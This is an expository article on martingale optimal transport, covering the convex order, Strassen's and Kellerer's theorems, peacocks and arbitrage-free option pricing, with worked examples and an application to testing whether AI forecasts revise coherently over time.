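# Martingale optimal transport and the consistency of AI forecasts over time

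## Martingales, and the two meanings of a forecast's horizon

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A common example is the total held by a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. The total rises or falls with every toss, but the expected total after the next toss is always the current one. The name comes from betting strategies popular in eighteenth-century France.

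Martingales are central to mathematical finance, where prices that allow no riskless profit behave like martingales under suitable probabilities. They also describe how a forecast of a single future event should change over time. Someone who gives a peace treaty a 40% chance today, and fully expects to give it 60% next week, should already give it 60%.

That second fact has become useful because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now produce many forecasts. We usually grade a forecast by waiting for the event, which for a forecast about 2036 means waiting until 2036. But we can check much sooner whether successive forecasts of the same event move as a martingale should. Mathematicians working on option prices have long studied a closely related problem, often with only partial information.

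### Conditional expectation and growing information

The expectation of a random quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A conditional expectation is the same average over only the outcomes that are still possible. MIT's lecture notes *Conditional expectations, filtration and martingales* (2013) define it for a quantity X and an event A by adding up X over the cases in which A holds, weighted by their probabilities, and dividing by the probability of A. For example, a fair die has expectation 3.5. If the throw is even, the conditional expectation is (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4, and if it is odd, 3. Until the player learns whether the throw is even or odd, the conditional expectation is itself random. It is 4 or 3 with probability one half each, so its average is 3.5, the same as the original expectation.

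An information set is everything a forecaster knows at a given date. The theory assumes that this set only grows, so the forecaster never forgets anything. Mathematicians call the growing sequence of sets a filtration and write Fₜ for the information set at date t. For the die, F₀ might be empty, F₁ contain whether the throw is even, and F₂ contain the number itself.

In this notation a sequence X is a martingale when, at every date t,

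E[Xₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Xₜ.

The condition covers a single step, but applying it repeatedly extends it to any number of steps. It constrains the average change in a forecast, which people easily confuse with the usual change. Suppose a forecaster gives a volcano a 5% chance of erupting first on Saturday and a 5% chance of erupting first on Sunday, hence 10% for the weekend. On 95 weekends out of 100, Saturday passes quietly and the forecast drops to about 5.3%. On the other five, it jumps to 100%. The average after Saturday is 0.95 × 5.3% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 10%, so the martingale condition holds even though a fall was 95% likely. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of AI agents that choose experiments, describes the rule as an agent being unable to predict the direction of its next change of belief. Strictly, the direction can be quite predictable,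 provided the average change is zero.

### The tower rule and a bet on two coins

Most sequences in nature are not martingales. A very hot day, for instance, tends to precede a cooler one. But Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, recall a general way of making one: take a single unknown quantity Z, leave it fixed, and compute its conditional expectation again and again as information accumulates. The proof rests on the tower rule:

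E[ E[Z | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ ] = E[Z | Fₜ].

The inner expectation is tomorrow's best estimate of Z. Its average over what we might learn tomorrow is today's best estimate. With finitely many cases, this holds because tomorrow's information splits each of today's cases into smaller ones, and the average over the whole case equals the average of the smaller cases' averages, weighted by probability. In the die example, 4 and 3 averaged to 3.5.

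For an event instead of a quantity, let Z equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that the expectation of Z is the event's probability. If pₜ is that probability given Fₜ, the tower rule becomes E[pₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = pₜ. A forecaster is coherent if all its forecasts are conditional probabilities from one probability model, given information that only grows. A coherent forecaster's successive probabilities for a fixed event therefore form a martingale.

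*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses a bet that pays if two fair coins, tossed one after the other, both land heads. The successive probabilities for one fixed question form a forecast path, and the change from one forecast to the next is a revision. The bet has four possible paths, each with probability one quarter.

| Tosses | Before any toss | After the first | After the second |
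|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| heads, tails | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| tails, heads | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| tails, tails | 25% | 0% | 0% |

From 25% the forecast goes to 50% or to 0% with equal chances, and the average of these is 25%. From 50% it goes to 100% or 0%, average 50%. From 0% it cannot move. (Augenblick and Rabin go on to measure how far a path travels, by its squared revisions.)

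The averages in this example use the forecaster's own probabilities, so an outside observer may see different ones. Suppose the coins land heads 60% of the time but the forecaster believes they are fair. The forecaster is still coherent, but someone who records many such bets will see an average forecast of 0.6 × 50% = 30% after the first toss, against 25% before it. Predictable revisions in a record can come from incoherence or from a coherent but mistaken model of the world, and the record alone may not be enough to tell which.

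### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, imagine someone who predicts every Monday, and again every Tuesday, whether it will rain that Friday. If the forecasts are always 80% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, we can tell without any weather records that they are not both calibrated. For Monday's forecasts to be calibrated, it would have to rain on 80% of Fridays, and for Tuesday's, on 20% of the same Fridays.

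Suppose the Monday forecast is 50%, and on Tuesday a television bulletin moves it to 60% in half the weeks and to 40% in the other half. Both days' forecasts are calibrated if it rains in 60% of the weeks when the forecast rises and 40% of the weeks when it falls. A Monday forecast of 55% would be inconsistent with the Tuesday forecasts, which average 50%.

Denain and Steinhardt conclude that well-calibrated beliefs must form a martingale. This holds if calibration means that the frequencies match the forecasts given the entire path so far. Calibration on each day separately is too weak to guarantee it. In a reversed version of the last example, the forecaster hears the bulletin before Monday's forecast, gives 60% or 40%, forgets it overnight and gives 50% every Tuesday. Monday's forecasts are calibrated, and so are Tuesday's, since it rains on half of all Fridays. But the forecasts are not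 a martingale, because every 60% predictably falls to 50%. The assumption that information only grows rules out such forgetting.

Steady forecasts can also be miscalibrated. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% every day makes no predictable revision before Friday, whether it rains in 30% of weeks or in 90%.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continually updated test of AI forecasting, points out that a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the bulletin example, Monday's 50% forecasts therefore score 0.25, while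 Tuesday's mix of 60% and 40% forecasts scores 0.24 on average. Both days' forecasts are calibrated, but Tuesday's score better because they contain more information.

### Arbitrage

Martingales also arise in financial theory, through the idea of an arbitrage, a set of trades that can never lose money and may gain some. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains on Friday, and traders quote it at 80 cents every Monday and 20 cents every Tuesday. Anyone can sell it on Monday, buy it back on Tuesday and keep 60 cents whether or not it rains.

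If the price is 50 cents on Monday and will be either 60 or 40 on Tuesday, the arbitrage opportunity is gone, because a buyer or a seller could lose ten cents. Monday's price is also a weighted average of Tuesday's two possible prices, with a weight of one half on each. If both Tuesday prices were below 50 cents, no positive weights would give that average. In simple markets like this one, ignoring interest, there is no arbitrage exactly when such positive weights exist, and the price is a martingale when they are used as probabilities. These weights need not match the true frequency of rain or any trader's opinion of it, whereas a coherent forecaster's forecasts are a martingale under the probabilities the forecaster holds.

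### Forecast date and target date

Every forecast has a forecast date, the day it is made, and a target date, the day or deadline it is about. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, writes the task as estimating P(Y(r) = 1 | data(≤ d)), where d is the forecast date and r the target date. "Horizon" commonly means the time between the two dates. The word can mislead because that time can change in two different ways, by moving the forecast date or by moving the target date.

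Economists' forecasts of national output show the difficulty. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) measures the horizon in weeks from the forecast to the end of the target year. On 1 July 2022, a forecast of growth in 2023 has a horizon of 78 weeks. There are two ways to get a forecast with a horizon of 26 weeks. One can wait until July 2023 and forecast the same target again, or one can forecast 2022 growth on 1 July 2022, which changes the target but not the forecaster's information.

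The literature uses "fixed horizon" in almost opposite ways. Krüger and Plett call repeated forecasts of one target "fixed-event" and use "fixed-horizon" when the forecast and target dates advance together, as in a daily forecast of the temperature twelve hours ahead. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, studied about 1,200 adjustments to successive forecasts of the same event and called their method "Fixed Horizon". AI benchmarks also fix the forecast date and vary the target date. For each question drawn from a data series, ForecastBench, by Karger and colleagues, collects eight forecasts on a single day, with target dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

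The martingale rule applies when the target is fixed and the forecast date moves. In an example from Foster and Stine, a quantity keeps a fraction 0.8 of its previous value each day and receives a random shock with mean zero. If it is 10 today, the best forecasts for the next three days are 8, 6.4 and 5.12. This predictable decline doesn't violate the rule, because the forecasts are about three different days.

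Today's forecast for the third day is 5.12. The forecast made tomorrow for that same day will be 0.64 times tomorrow's value, whose expected value is 8, so the expected forecast is 0.64 × 8 = 5.12. If tomorrow's value is 9 instead, the forecast rises to 5.76, but nobody could have known that today. The successive forecasts of one future value therefore form a martingale, although the quantity itself does not.

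### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model used as a forecaster receives a question, retrieves news and gives a probability. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of environments for training and testing such systems, has a typical setup. The model gets the question, the criteria for resolving it, a forecast date to treat as today, and tools for searching an archive of articles and fetching their full text. Designs differ mainly in how much they search. Several systems in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), an experiment on planted fake news, retrieve once and forecast once from five passages. Murphy's agent takes up to ten steps, updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it goes.

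*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that single runs are unstable because a run may miss a key piece of information or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate. The system therefore runs several agents independently and reconciles their results. Murphy measured how much forecasts varied across repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same prediction-market question. The standard deviation averaged 0.094, or about nine percentage points, without the running summary and 0.030 with it.

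Each run usually starts afresh. In Murphy's worked example, all five runs begin at 50%. The design's starting context contains instructions, the question, the cut-off date and a prior such as a market price, but not the system's own answer from last week. To get a forecast path, one would normally rerun the system on each forecast date and combine the answers into a sequence, which doesn't guarantee that a later run will have the information an earlier one found. The theory assumes that the information set grows over time, so this assumption needs to be checked here.

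Forecasts can still be accurate despite this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Such scores compare forecasts with outcomes, so they do not establish whether the revisions along a path were predictable.

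### Marginals, couplings and the question they raise

With complete paths, we can look at the revisions directly, but often we have only partial information. The marginal distribution of a quantity is its distribution at one date, without its links to other dates. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values across dates. Similarly, if two events each have probability 50%, the chance that both happen can be anything from 0% to 50%. Karger and colleagues ask for such joint probabilities in ForecastBench, where a record high in the American stock market and a recession are surely connected, while a record high and a Spanish victory in the World Cup probably are not.

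A coupling is a joint distribution with prescribed marginals. In the two-coin bet, the forecast after the first toss is 50% or 0% with equal probability, and the final outcome is "two heads" with probability one quarter. The table gives two couplings of these marginals, the one the coins produce and one in which the forecast and the outcome are independent.

| Forecast after first toss | Outcome | Probability with the coins | Probability if independent |
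|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | two heads | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 50% | anything else | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0% | two heads | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0% | anything else | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Both columns have the same marginals, but only the coins' column is a martingale coupling, meaning that the expected later value, given the earlier one, equals the earlier one. In the independent column, two heads follow a quarter of the time even after a forecast of 0%. These marginals have no other martingale coupling, because two heads must never follow a forecast of 0%. The forgetful weather forecaster's marginals, 60% or 40% on Monday and always 50% on Tuesday, have no martingale coupling.

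The prices of many options that expire on the same day imply a distribution for the share price on that day, because each option's payoff depends on that price. They do not determine how the share price on one expiry date is linked to the price on another. Similarly, an archive that preserves only how often each probability was forecast on each date does not show how forecasts on different dates are linked. Whether a martingale could have produced the distributions depends on how their spread changes from date to date, in a sense that the convex order makes exact. The same question arises when only some of the distributions are known.

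## When a martingale with given distributions exists

A martingale with given marginal distributions, such as those implied by option prices, exists exactly when the distributions never become less spread out over time, in the sense of the convex order. Strassen proved this in 1965 for a sequence of dates, and Kellerer in 1972 for a continuum of dates.

### The convex order

A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with x² and |x|. *Peacocks nearby* (Gerhold and Gülüm, 2018) defines one distribution as smaller in convex order than another if the average of every convex function under the first is no larger than its average under the second, whenever both averages are finite. Convex functions give extra weight to values far from the centre, so the larger distribution is more dispersed. The two distributions must have equal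 means because x and −x are both convex.

Nobody can check every convex function in turn, but it is enough to check those of the form max(x − K, 0), which are zero up to K and then rise with slope one. A convex function with finitely many bends is a straight line plus a positive multiple of one such function for each bend, and every other convex function is a limit of these. Two distributions with the same mean are therefore in convex order exactly when

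E[max(S₁ − K, 0)] ≤ E[max(S₂ − K, 0)] for every number K.

Each side is the average payoff of a call option, the right to buy the share at the price K. Gerhold and Gülüm call this average, as a function of K, the call function of the distribution.

Suppose a price is 90 or 110 on the first date, with probability 1/2 each, and 70, 100 or 130 on the second, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both distributions have mean 100.

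| K | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second date | 30 | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The call functions are straight lines between possible prices, so comparing them at the prices in the table is enough to compare them at every K. For continuous distributions, a computer can make the same comparison on a grid. In *Understanding Short-Term Implied Volatility Dynamics* (2024), for example, the call functions of fitted share-price models rise with the date for all six pairs of parameter settings.

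A larger variance at the later date does not guarantee that a martingale exists. Suppose the second price were 50, 100 or 150 with probabilities 5%, 90% and 5%. Its mean is still 100, and its variance is 250, against 100 on the first date. But at K = 100 the call function falls from 5 to 2.5. The price is always 10 away from 100 on the first date but on average only 5 away on the second, and a martingale's expected distance from a fixed value cannot fall over time.

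### Why a martingale's distributions spread out

The reason is Jensen's inequality. Let φ be convex and let X have mean m. Some straight line touches the graph of φ at m and never rises above it. The average of φ(X) is therefore at least the line's average height at X, which equals its height at m, so E[φ(X)] ≥ φ(m).

Now apply this to the later value of a martingale, given everything known at an earlier date s:

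E[φ(Sₜ) | Fₛ] ≥ φ(E[Sₜ | Fₛ]) = φ(Sₛ).

Averaging both sides over the possible information at date s gives E[φ(Sₜ)] ≥ E[φ(Sₛ)]. This holds for every convex function φ, so the distributions increase in convex order.

The forgetful weather forecaster, who gives 60% or 40% on Monday and always 50% on Tuesday, fails this test. The average squared distance from 50 falls from 100 on Monday to zero on Tuesday.

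### Strassen's theorem and a family of couplings

Strassen proved the converse. If each distribution in a sequence has a finite mean and is no larger in convex order than the next, some martingale has these marginals. The hard part of the proof is the case of two dates. For more dates, we can draw the first price from its distribution, draw the second using a martingale coupling of dates one and two, draw the third from the second price alone using a martingale coupling of dates two and three, and so on.

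In the 90/110 example we can find every martingale coupling by hand. Let a be the chance that a price of 90 goes to 130. The expected next price from 90 must be 90, which is 10 below the middle value of 100. Since 70 and 130 are each 30 away from 100, the chance of going to 70 must be 10/30 more than a, or 1/3 + a. The chance of going to 100 is the remaining 2/3 − 2a.

The second marginal then determines the probability of moving from 110 to each final price. Half of all paths start at 90 and half at 110, and a quarter of all paths end at 70, so the probabilities of reaching 70 from 90 and from 110 add up to 1/2. The corresponding probabilities also add up to 1/2 for 130, and they add up to 1 for 100.

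| Starting price | to 70 | to 100 | to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1/3 + a | 2/3 − 2a | a |
| 110 | 1/6 − a | 1/3 + 2a | 1/2 − a |

The expected price from 110 is 110 for every a. All six entries are probabilities as long as a is between 0 and 1/6, so the martingale couplings form a one-parameter family. A price of 90 never reaches 130 when a = 0, and a price of 110 never falls to 70 when a = 1/6.

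The expected squared change between the two dates is 350 for every martingale in the family, because for a martingale it equals the difference between the two variances, here 450 − 100. But the expected squared change given the first price depends on a. It is 200 + 1800a after a price of 90 and 500 − 1800a after 110. The price is therefore much more volatile after a rise when a is smallest, and after a fall when a is largest, although every option on a single date has the same expected payoff in both cases. Martingale optimal transport is the study of how far the expected value of a given payoff can vary over such a family.

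### Distributions that almost fit

In practice we estimate the distributions, so they may violate the convex order slightly. Gerhold and Gülüm ask how far we would have to change them to restore it. One distance they use is the infinity Wasserstein distance, the smallest h for which we can turn one distribution into the other without moving any outcome by more than h. For this distance, they reduce the question to explicit conditions on the call functions.

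For the forgetful forecaster, the answer is five percentage points. Moving Monday's forecasts to 55% and 45% and splitting Tuesday's 50% into the same two values makes the two distributions equal. With any smaller change, Monday's forecasts would still be further apart than Tuesday's.

The answer depends heavily on the measure of distance. Gerhold and Gülüm also consider the Lévy and Prokhorov distances, which let a small share of the probability move any distance. Under these distances, there are always distributions in convex order arbitrarily close to the original ones, because a tiny chance of an extreme price can add whatever spread is missing. Data would hardly ever reveal such a chance. Extreme values can add much less spread to forecasts, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

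### Kellerer's theorem

Kellerer's theorem covers a continuum of dates, such as every moment of a year. If the distributions increase in convex order, some Markov martingale has them as its marginals. In a Markov process, the future depends on the past only through the current value.

*Root to Kellerer* (Beiglböck, Huesmann and Stebegg, 2015) gives a short modern proof. It begins with a countable set of dates that includes the last one and comes arbitrarily close to every other. Strassen's theorem provides martingales with the right marginals on any finite selection of these dates. Adding a date to the selection may rule out some of these martingales, but never all. The remaining step is to find a single martingale with the right marginals on every date in the set.

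Compactness guarantees that there is one. In a compact space, if any finite number of closed sets have a member in common, then all of them do. Two facts make the argument work here:

- Probability cannot escape to infinity. The function max(|x| − n, 0) is convex, so its average at any date is at most its average at the last date, which is close to zero when n is large.
- A limit of these martingales is again a martingale. For two dates s and t, the martingale condition is equivalent to h(Sₛ)(Sₜ − Sₛ) having average zero for every continuous function h that vanishes outside a bounded interval, and these equations survive the limit.

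If the marginals are right-continuous in time, we can then extend the martingale to the remaining dates by taking limits from the right. A change of time scale reduces every other case to this one.

#### How the Markov property can disappear

This argument does not yet give a Markov martingale, because a limit of Markov processes need not be Markov. Here is an example with three dates and a small positive number ε. The price starts at 90 or 110. On the second date, it moves from 110 to 100 + ε or 120 − ε, and from 90 to 100 − ε or 80 + ε, with equal chances in each case. On the third date, a price of 100 − ε moves up or down by ten with equal chances, and every other price stays the same.

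This is a Markov martingale for every small positive ε, since the second price determines what can happen next. As ε shrinks to zero, the prices 100 + ε and 100 − ε merge into a single price of 100. The price then stays at 100 if it came from 110 and moves by ten if it came from 90. The limit is still a martingale, but it is no longer Markov, because what happens after 100 depends on the earlier price.

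#### Lipschitz–Markov kernels

Kellerer's remedy was to require a stronger property, called Lipschitz–Markov, that does survive limits. A kernel gives the distribution of the later price for each earlier price x. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. In a martingale, the later price has mean x when the earlier price is x, so the distributions that follow x and x′ are at least |x − x′| apart. The kernel is Lipschitz–Markov if this distance is exactly |x − x′|, except for a set of starting prices with probability zero. Equivalently, a higher starting price never lowers the chance of finishing above any given level.

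Every coupling in the 90/110 family has this property. A coupling in which 110 stays at 110 while 90 moves to 50 or 130 with equal probability does not, because the starting prices are 20 apart but the distributions that follow them are 40 apart. In the three-date example, the prices 100 + ε and 100 − ε are 2ε apart, but the distributions that follow them are ten apart. The Lipschitz–Markov condition rules this out by requiring nearby prices to be followed by similar distributions, so if two prices merge in the limit, the distributions that follow them merge as well.

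We still need a Lipschitz–Markov coupling for any two distributions in convex order. Beiglböck and colleagues obtain one from a stopping rule that Root published in 1969. The rule uses Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the interval's length. The path starts at a price drawn from the first distribution and stops when it hits a closed price level. Levels may close at different times and never reopen, and together the closed levels form a barrier. Root showed that a suitable barrier gives the stopped price the second distribution.

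In the 90/110 example, 70 and 130 are closed from the start and 100 closes at some later time r. If r were zero, two thirds of the paths would stop at 100. A later r lets more paths cross 100, and for some r exactly half of all paths stop there. The setup is symmetric about 100, so the chance of going from 90 to 130 equals the chance of going from 110 to 70. Thus a = 1/6 − a, and Root's rule gives a = 1/12, the middle of the family.

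The rule always gives a Lipschitz–Markov coupling. If two paths start at different prices and the same random changes drive both, the gap between them stays constant until one stops. The level where it stops is closed from then on, so the other path can reach that level but not cross it. The path that started lower therefore never finishes higher.

Chaining Root couplings gives a Lipschitz–Markov martingale for any finite set of dates, and the compactness argument then works as before. The choice of coupling matters because, as Beiglböck and colleagues point out, several other well-known martingale couplings lack the Lipschitz–Markov property.

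In *A new proof of Kellerer's theorem*, Hirsch and Roynette (2011) instead approximate the martingale by solutions of stochastic differential equations. They rely on a uniqueness result for the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes over time.

Compactness shows that a martingale exists without giving a formula for it. In *Shadow martingales*, Brückerhoff, Huesmann and Juillet (2020) construct one for any family of distributions increasing in convex order. They divide the initial distribution into a growing series of portions and keep each portion as concentrated over time as the marginals allow. For suitable ways of dividing it, this determines a unique martingale.

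### Peacocks

A peacock is a family of distributions, one for each date, that increases in convex order. The name is a pun on the French abbreviation PCOC, for *processus croissant pour l'ordre convexe* ("process increasing in the convex order"). Some authors use the name for a random process whose distributions form such a family.

The process itself need not be a martingale. In geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of a share price, the price at time t is exp(Bₜ − t/2), where B is a Brownian motion that starts at 0. The expected price is always 1. Its running average is

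Nₜ = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ exp(Bₛ − s/2) ds.

This average is not a martingale, because whenever the price is above its average so far, we should expect the average to rise. But the average is a peacock, as Carr, Ewald and Xiao proved in 2008 (recounted in Bogso, 2015, *An application of multivariate total positivity to peacocks*). Its mean stays at 1, while its variance grows from about 0.44 at time 1 to about 1.19 at time 2.

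By Kellerer's theorem, some martingale has the same distribution as the running average at every date. Baker and Yor constructed one explicitly. Substituting s = tu turns Nₜ into the average of exp(Bₜᵤ − tu/2) over all u between 0 and 1. They replaced Bₜᵤ with a Brownian sheet, a random surface W(u, t). For each fixed t, W(u, t) has the same distribution as Bₜᵤ as a function of u, so the replacement doesn't change the distribution of the average. For each fixed u, exp(W(u, t) − tu/2) is a martingale in t, and an average of such martingales is a martingale.

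Such explicit constructions are useful because, as Bogso notes, Kellerer's proof doesn't help to recognise a peacock or to build a matching martingale. For many of Bogso's new peacocks, finding one is still an open problem.

### Different martingales with the same marginals

The 90/110 family has many martingales for two marginals. Even specifying the distribution at every moment does not guarantee a unique martingale. Brownian motion started at 0 is normally distributed at time t with mean 0 and variance t. Hamza and Klebaner asked whether other martingales have the same marginals, and some do. Oleszkiewicz named the continuous ones "fake Brownian motions". Hobson (2012), in *Fake exponential Brownian motion*, constructed continuous martingales that are not geometric Brownian motion but share all its marginals. A martingale with jumps can also have normal marginals. A construction in *Stability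 of the shadow projection and the left-curtain coupling* (2014) turns a family of normal distributions into a martingale whose jumps all go downward.

These examples leave open whether a martingale that is both continuous and Markov could be fake. The answer depends on which version of the Markov property it has. The ordinary version requires that, at any fixed date, the present value is enough to predict the future as well as the full history would. The strong version requires this at random times too, such as the first time the price reaches 2.

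*From Bachelier to Dupire via Optimal Transport* (Beiglböck, Pammer and Schachermayer, 2021) illustrates the difference with an example from the 1950s. A price starts at 1 and follows geometric Brownian motion. If it reaches 2 before time 1/2, it freezes there until time 1. Otherwise it keeps moving, even if it reaches 2 later. At any fixed date after 1/2, a moving price has probability zero of being exactly 2, so a price of 2 means that the price is frozen, and the process is Markov. But a moving price may well pass through 2 at some random time, and the price alone does not then show whether it is frozen.

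In this model, an option to buy the share can be worth less when the share price is higher. After time 1/2, the right to buy at 2 is worthless when the share price is exactly 2 but has some value when it is 1.99. There is still no arbitrage, because the share price is a martingale.

Beiglböck, Lowther and colleagues (2021), in *Faking Brownian motion with continuous Markov martingales*, use a similar idea to build a continuous, Markov fake. Their Brownian motion starts from a normal distribution with variance 1, so its variance at time t is 1 + t. They choose a set C between −1 and 1 that contains no interval but has positive total length. Particles that start in C stay where they are for a random time before moving. The Brownian density at each point of C falls over time, and they choose the waiting times so that the density of waiting particles falls at the same rate. At 0, for example,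 the Brownian density is proportional to 1/√(1 + t), so half of the particles that start in C very close to 0 are still waiting at time 3.

All other particles are "busy" and follow Brownian paths with all time spent inside C removed. They still move continuously because C contains no interval to jump across. Lazy particles become busy when their wait ends, and the flows balance so that the marginals outside C are also exactly Brownian. At a fixed date a busy particle is almost never in C, so one can tell a particle's kind from its position. But a busy particle can meet a lazy one at a random moment, and the strong Markov property fails because their futures differ.

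No such fake can have the strong Markov property, because Lowther proved that at most one continuous, strong Markov martingale has a given set of marginals, a result discussed in *Martingale Marginals* (2022). Lowther also showed that one exists if the distributions of the peacock vary continuously over time and none has a gap in its range of possible values. Gaps are a problem because a continuous path cannot jump across them. *Mixture-Preserving, Arbitrage-Free Interpolation for Volatility-Surface Models* (2026) avoids gaps by using densities that are positive everywhere, which leaves only the convex order to check.

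We therefore need assumptions about a process's paths to identify it from its distributions. Continuity and the strong Markov property are familiar modelling assumptions for a share price, but a forecaster's probability often jumps when news arrives, and the forecaster may remember much more than the current number.

### Several dimensions

So far the quantity has been a single number, like a share price or the probability of one event, but it can also be a vector, like the prices of several shares or the probabilities of several events. Jensen's inequality and Strassen's theorem still hold for vectors. However, checking call functions is no longer enough to establish convex order, because some convex functions of several variables can't be built from functions with a single straight bend. Beiglböck and colleagues noted in 2015 that the compactness argument for a continuum of dates also carries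 over. Some martingale therefore still exists, which is enough for forecasts to be coherent, since a coherent forecaster doesn't have to be Markov.

For half a century, it was unclear whether we can still choose the martingale to be Markov. Juillet found a peacock in the plane with no Lipschitz–Markov martingale, so the usual proof cannot work there. Juillet also showed that the dates must be fully ordered to guarantee that a martingale exists. If two parameters replace the date, and some pairs of parameter values can't be ordered, there may be no martingale, even for distributions on the real line.

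In *A regularized Kellerer theorem in arbitrary dimension*, which dates from 2022, Pammer, Robinson and Schachermayer (2024) gave what they believe is the first extension of the Markov result to several dimensions. They take a peacock that varies continuously and has finite variances, and add independent normal noise of variance ε(t + δ) to each coordinate at time t. For any positive ε and δ, however small, a continuous, strong Markov martingale has the resulting distributions. This martingale need not be unique. In the plane, they found a continuous, strong Markov martingale that has the marginals of Brownian motion but is not Brownian motion.

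They also showed that the theorem can fail without the noise. In their counterexample, a point starts at the origin of a plane and always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance from the origin grows steadily, so at time t it lies on a circle of radius √t. Four-dimensional space contains two planes that meet only at the origin, and a fair coin tossed at time 0 decides which of them the point moves in. At every later time, the point's distribution is uniform over two circles that do not meet. A continuous path with these marginals must stay in one plane. The position at time 0 is the origin for both planes, but the plane can be determined from the path immediately afterwards. The process is therefore not Markov at time 0.

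A process with jumps can avoid this problem by jumping between the circles, and Pammer and colleagues construct a Markov martingale that does so. They then rule out such jumps by making the circles grow in turn, one staying fixed while the other expands. While the circle in the second plane is fixed, the average length of the position's component in that plane does not change. This length is a convex function of position, so under a martingale its expected value cannot fall from any starting point. Because the average is constant, the expected value cannot rise from any starting point either. A point on the other circle, where the length is zero, therefore cannot jump across. No Markov martingale has these marginals, with or without jumps. Adding noise with variance t, which vanishes at time 0, does not always make one possible.

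The counterexamples show that the direct extension of Kellerer's theorem is false in four dimensions, under the convention that whatever the path reveals immediately after time 0 is already known at time 0. This convention is standard in the theory of random processes, and Pammer and colleagues also defend it on financial grounds, arguing that a trader can use an announcement from the moment it is made. Without it, the continuous two-circle process is Markov. They leave open whether some other peacock has no Markov martingale even without the convention, and no later work appears to have settled the question.

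## Building an arbitrage-free price model from option quotes

A call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price K, called the strike. If the share price is S on the expiry date, the option pays max(S − K, 0). Traders quote prices for many strikes and several expiry dates at once. We can use these quotes to work out probabilities for future share prices, and then build a martingale that reproduces the quotes.

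### Risk-neutral probabilities

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will cost either 120 or 90 in a year, and a bank lends and borrows at 5% interest. A call with strike 105 will pay 15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can reproduce this payoff by buying half a share for 50 and borrowing 42.86. The debt grows to 45, so the trader ends with 60 − 45 = 15 if the share rises and 45 − 45 = 0 if it falls. The call must therefore cost 50 − 42.86 = 7.14. At any other price, a trader could buy whichever is cheaper, the call or the portfolio that reproduces it, sell the other and keep the difference.

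We get the same price by giving each outcome probability one half. The average payoff is then 7.5, and discounting it (dividing by 1.05 to convert next year's money into today's) gives 7.14. The average share price under these probabilities is 105, which discounts to 100, so the discounted share price is a martingale. Traders call the probabilities risk-neutral, because an investor who believed them and ignored risk would expect every asset to earn the bank's interest rate.

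Like the weights in the rain-ticket example, risk-neutral probabilities need not match anyone's opinion. If every trader were 80% sure of a rise, they would all expect a share price of 114, but the call would still cost 7.14 as long as the share cost 100, because half a share and a loan would still reproduce its payoff. The risk-neutral probability of a rise is the price, paid in a year's time, of a ticket that pays one dollar if the share rises. That price is 50 cents, or 48 cents if the buyer pays today.

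The fundamental theorem of asset pricing is that a model has no arbitrage exactly when some set of probabilities makes every discounted price a martingale and gives zero probability to the same events as the model does. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* (Cohen, Reisinger and Wang, 2020) uses a simplified form of this theorem. If the share has more than two possible future prices, the share and the bank account alone do not determine these probabilities. Option prices supply much of the missing information. The examples below ignore interest.

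### Reading a distribution from call prices

Let C(K) be the price of a call with strike K, and p(s) the risk-neutral probability density of the share price on the expiry date. Then

C(K) = ∫ max(s − K, 0) p(s) ds.

If we raise the strike by one cent, the option pays one cent less whenever the share ends above the strike, and otherwise still pays nothing. The slope of C at K is therefore minus the probability that the share ends above K. Differentiating once more gives

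C″(K) = p(K).

This is the Breeden–Litzenberger rule, published in 1978. A trade called a butterfly also measures the second derivative directly. A trader buys one call with strike K − h and one with strike K + h, and sells two with strike K. Here are the payoffs for strikes 70, 100 and 130.

| Share price at expiry | 70 | 85 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at 70, bought | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
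| Two calls at 100, sold | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −60 | −90 |
| One call at 130, bought | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Butterfly | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

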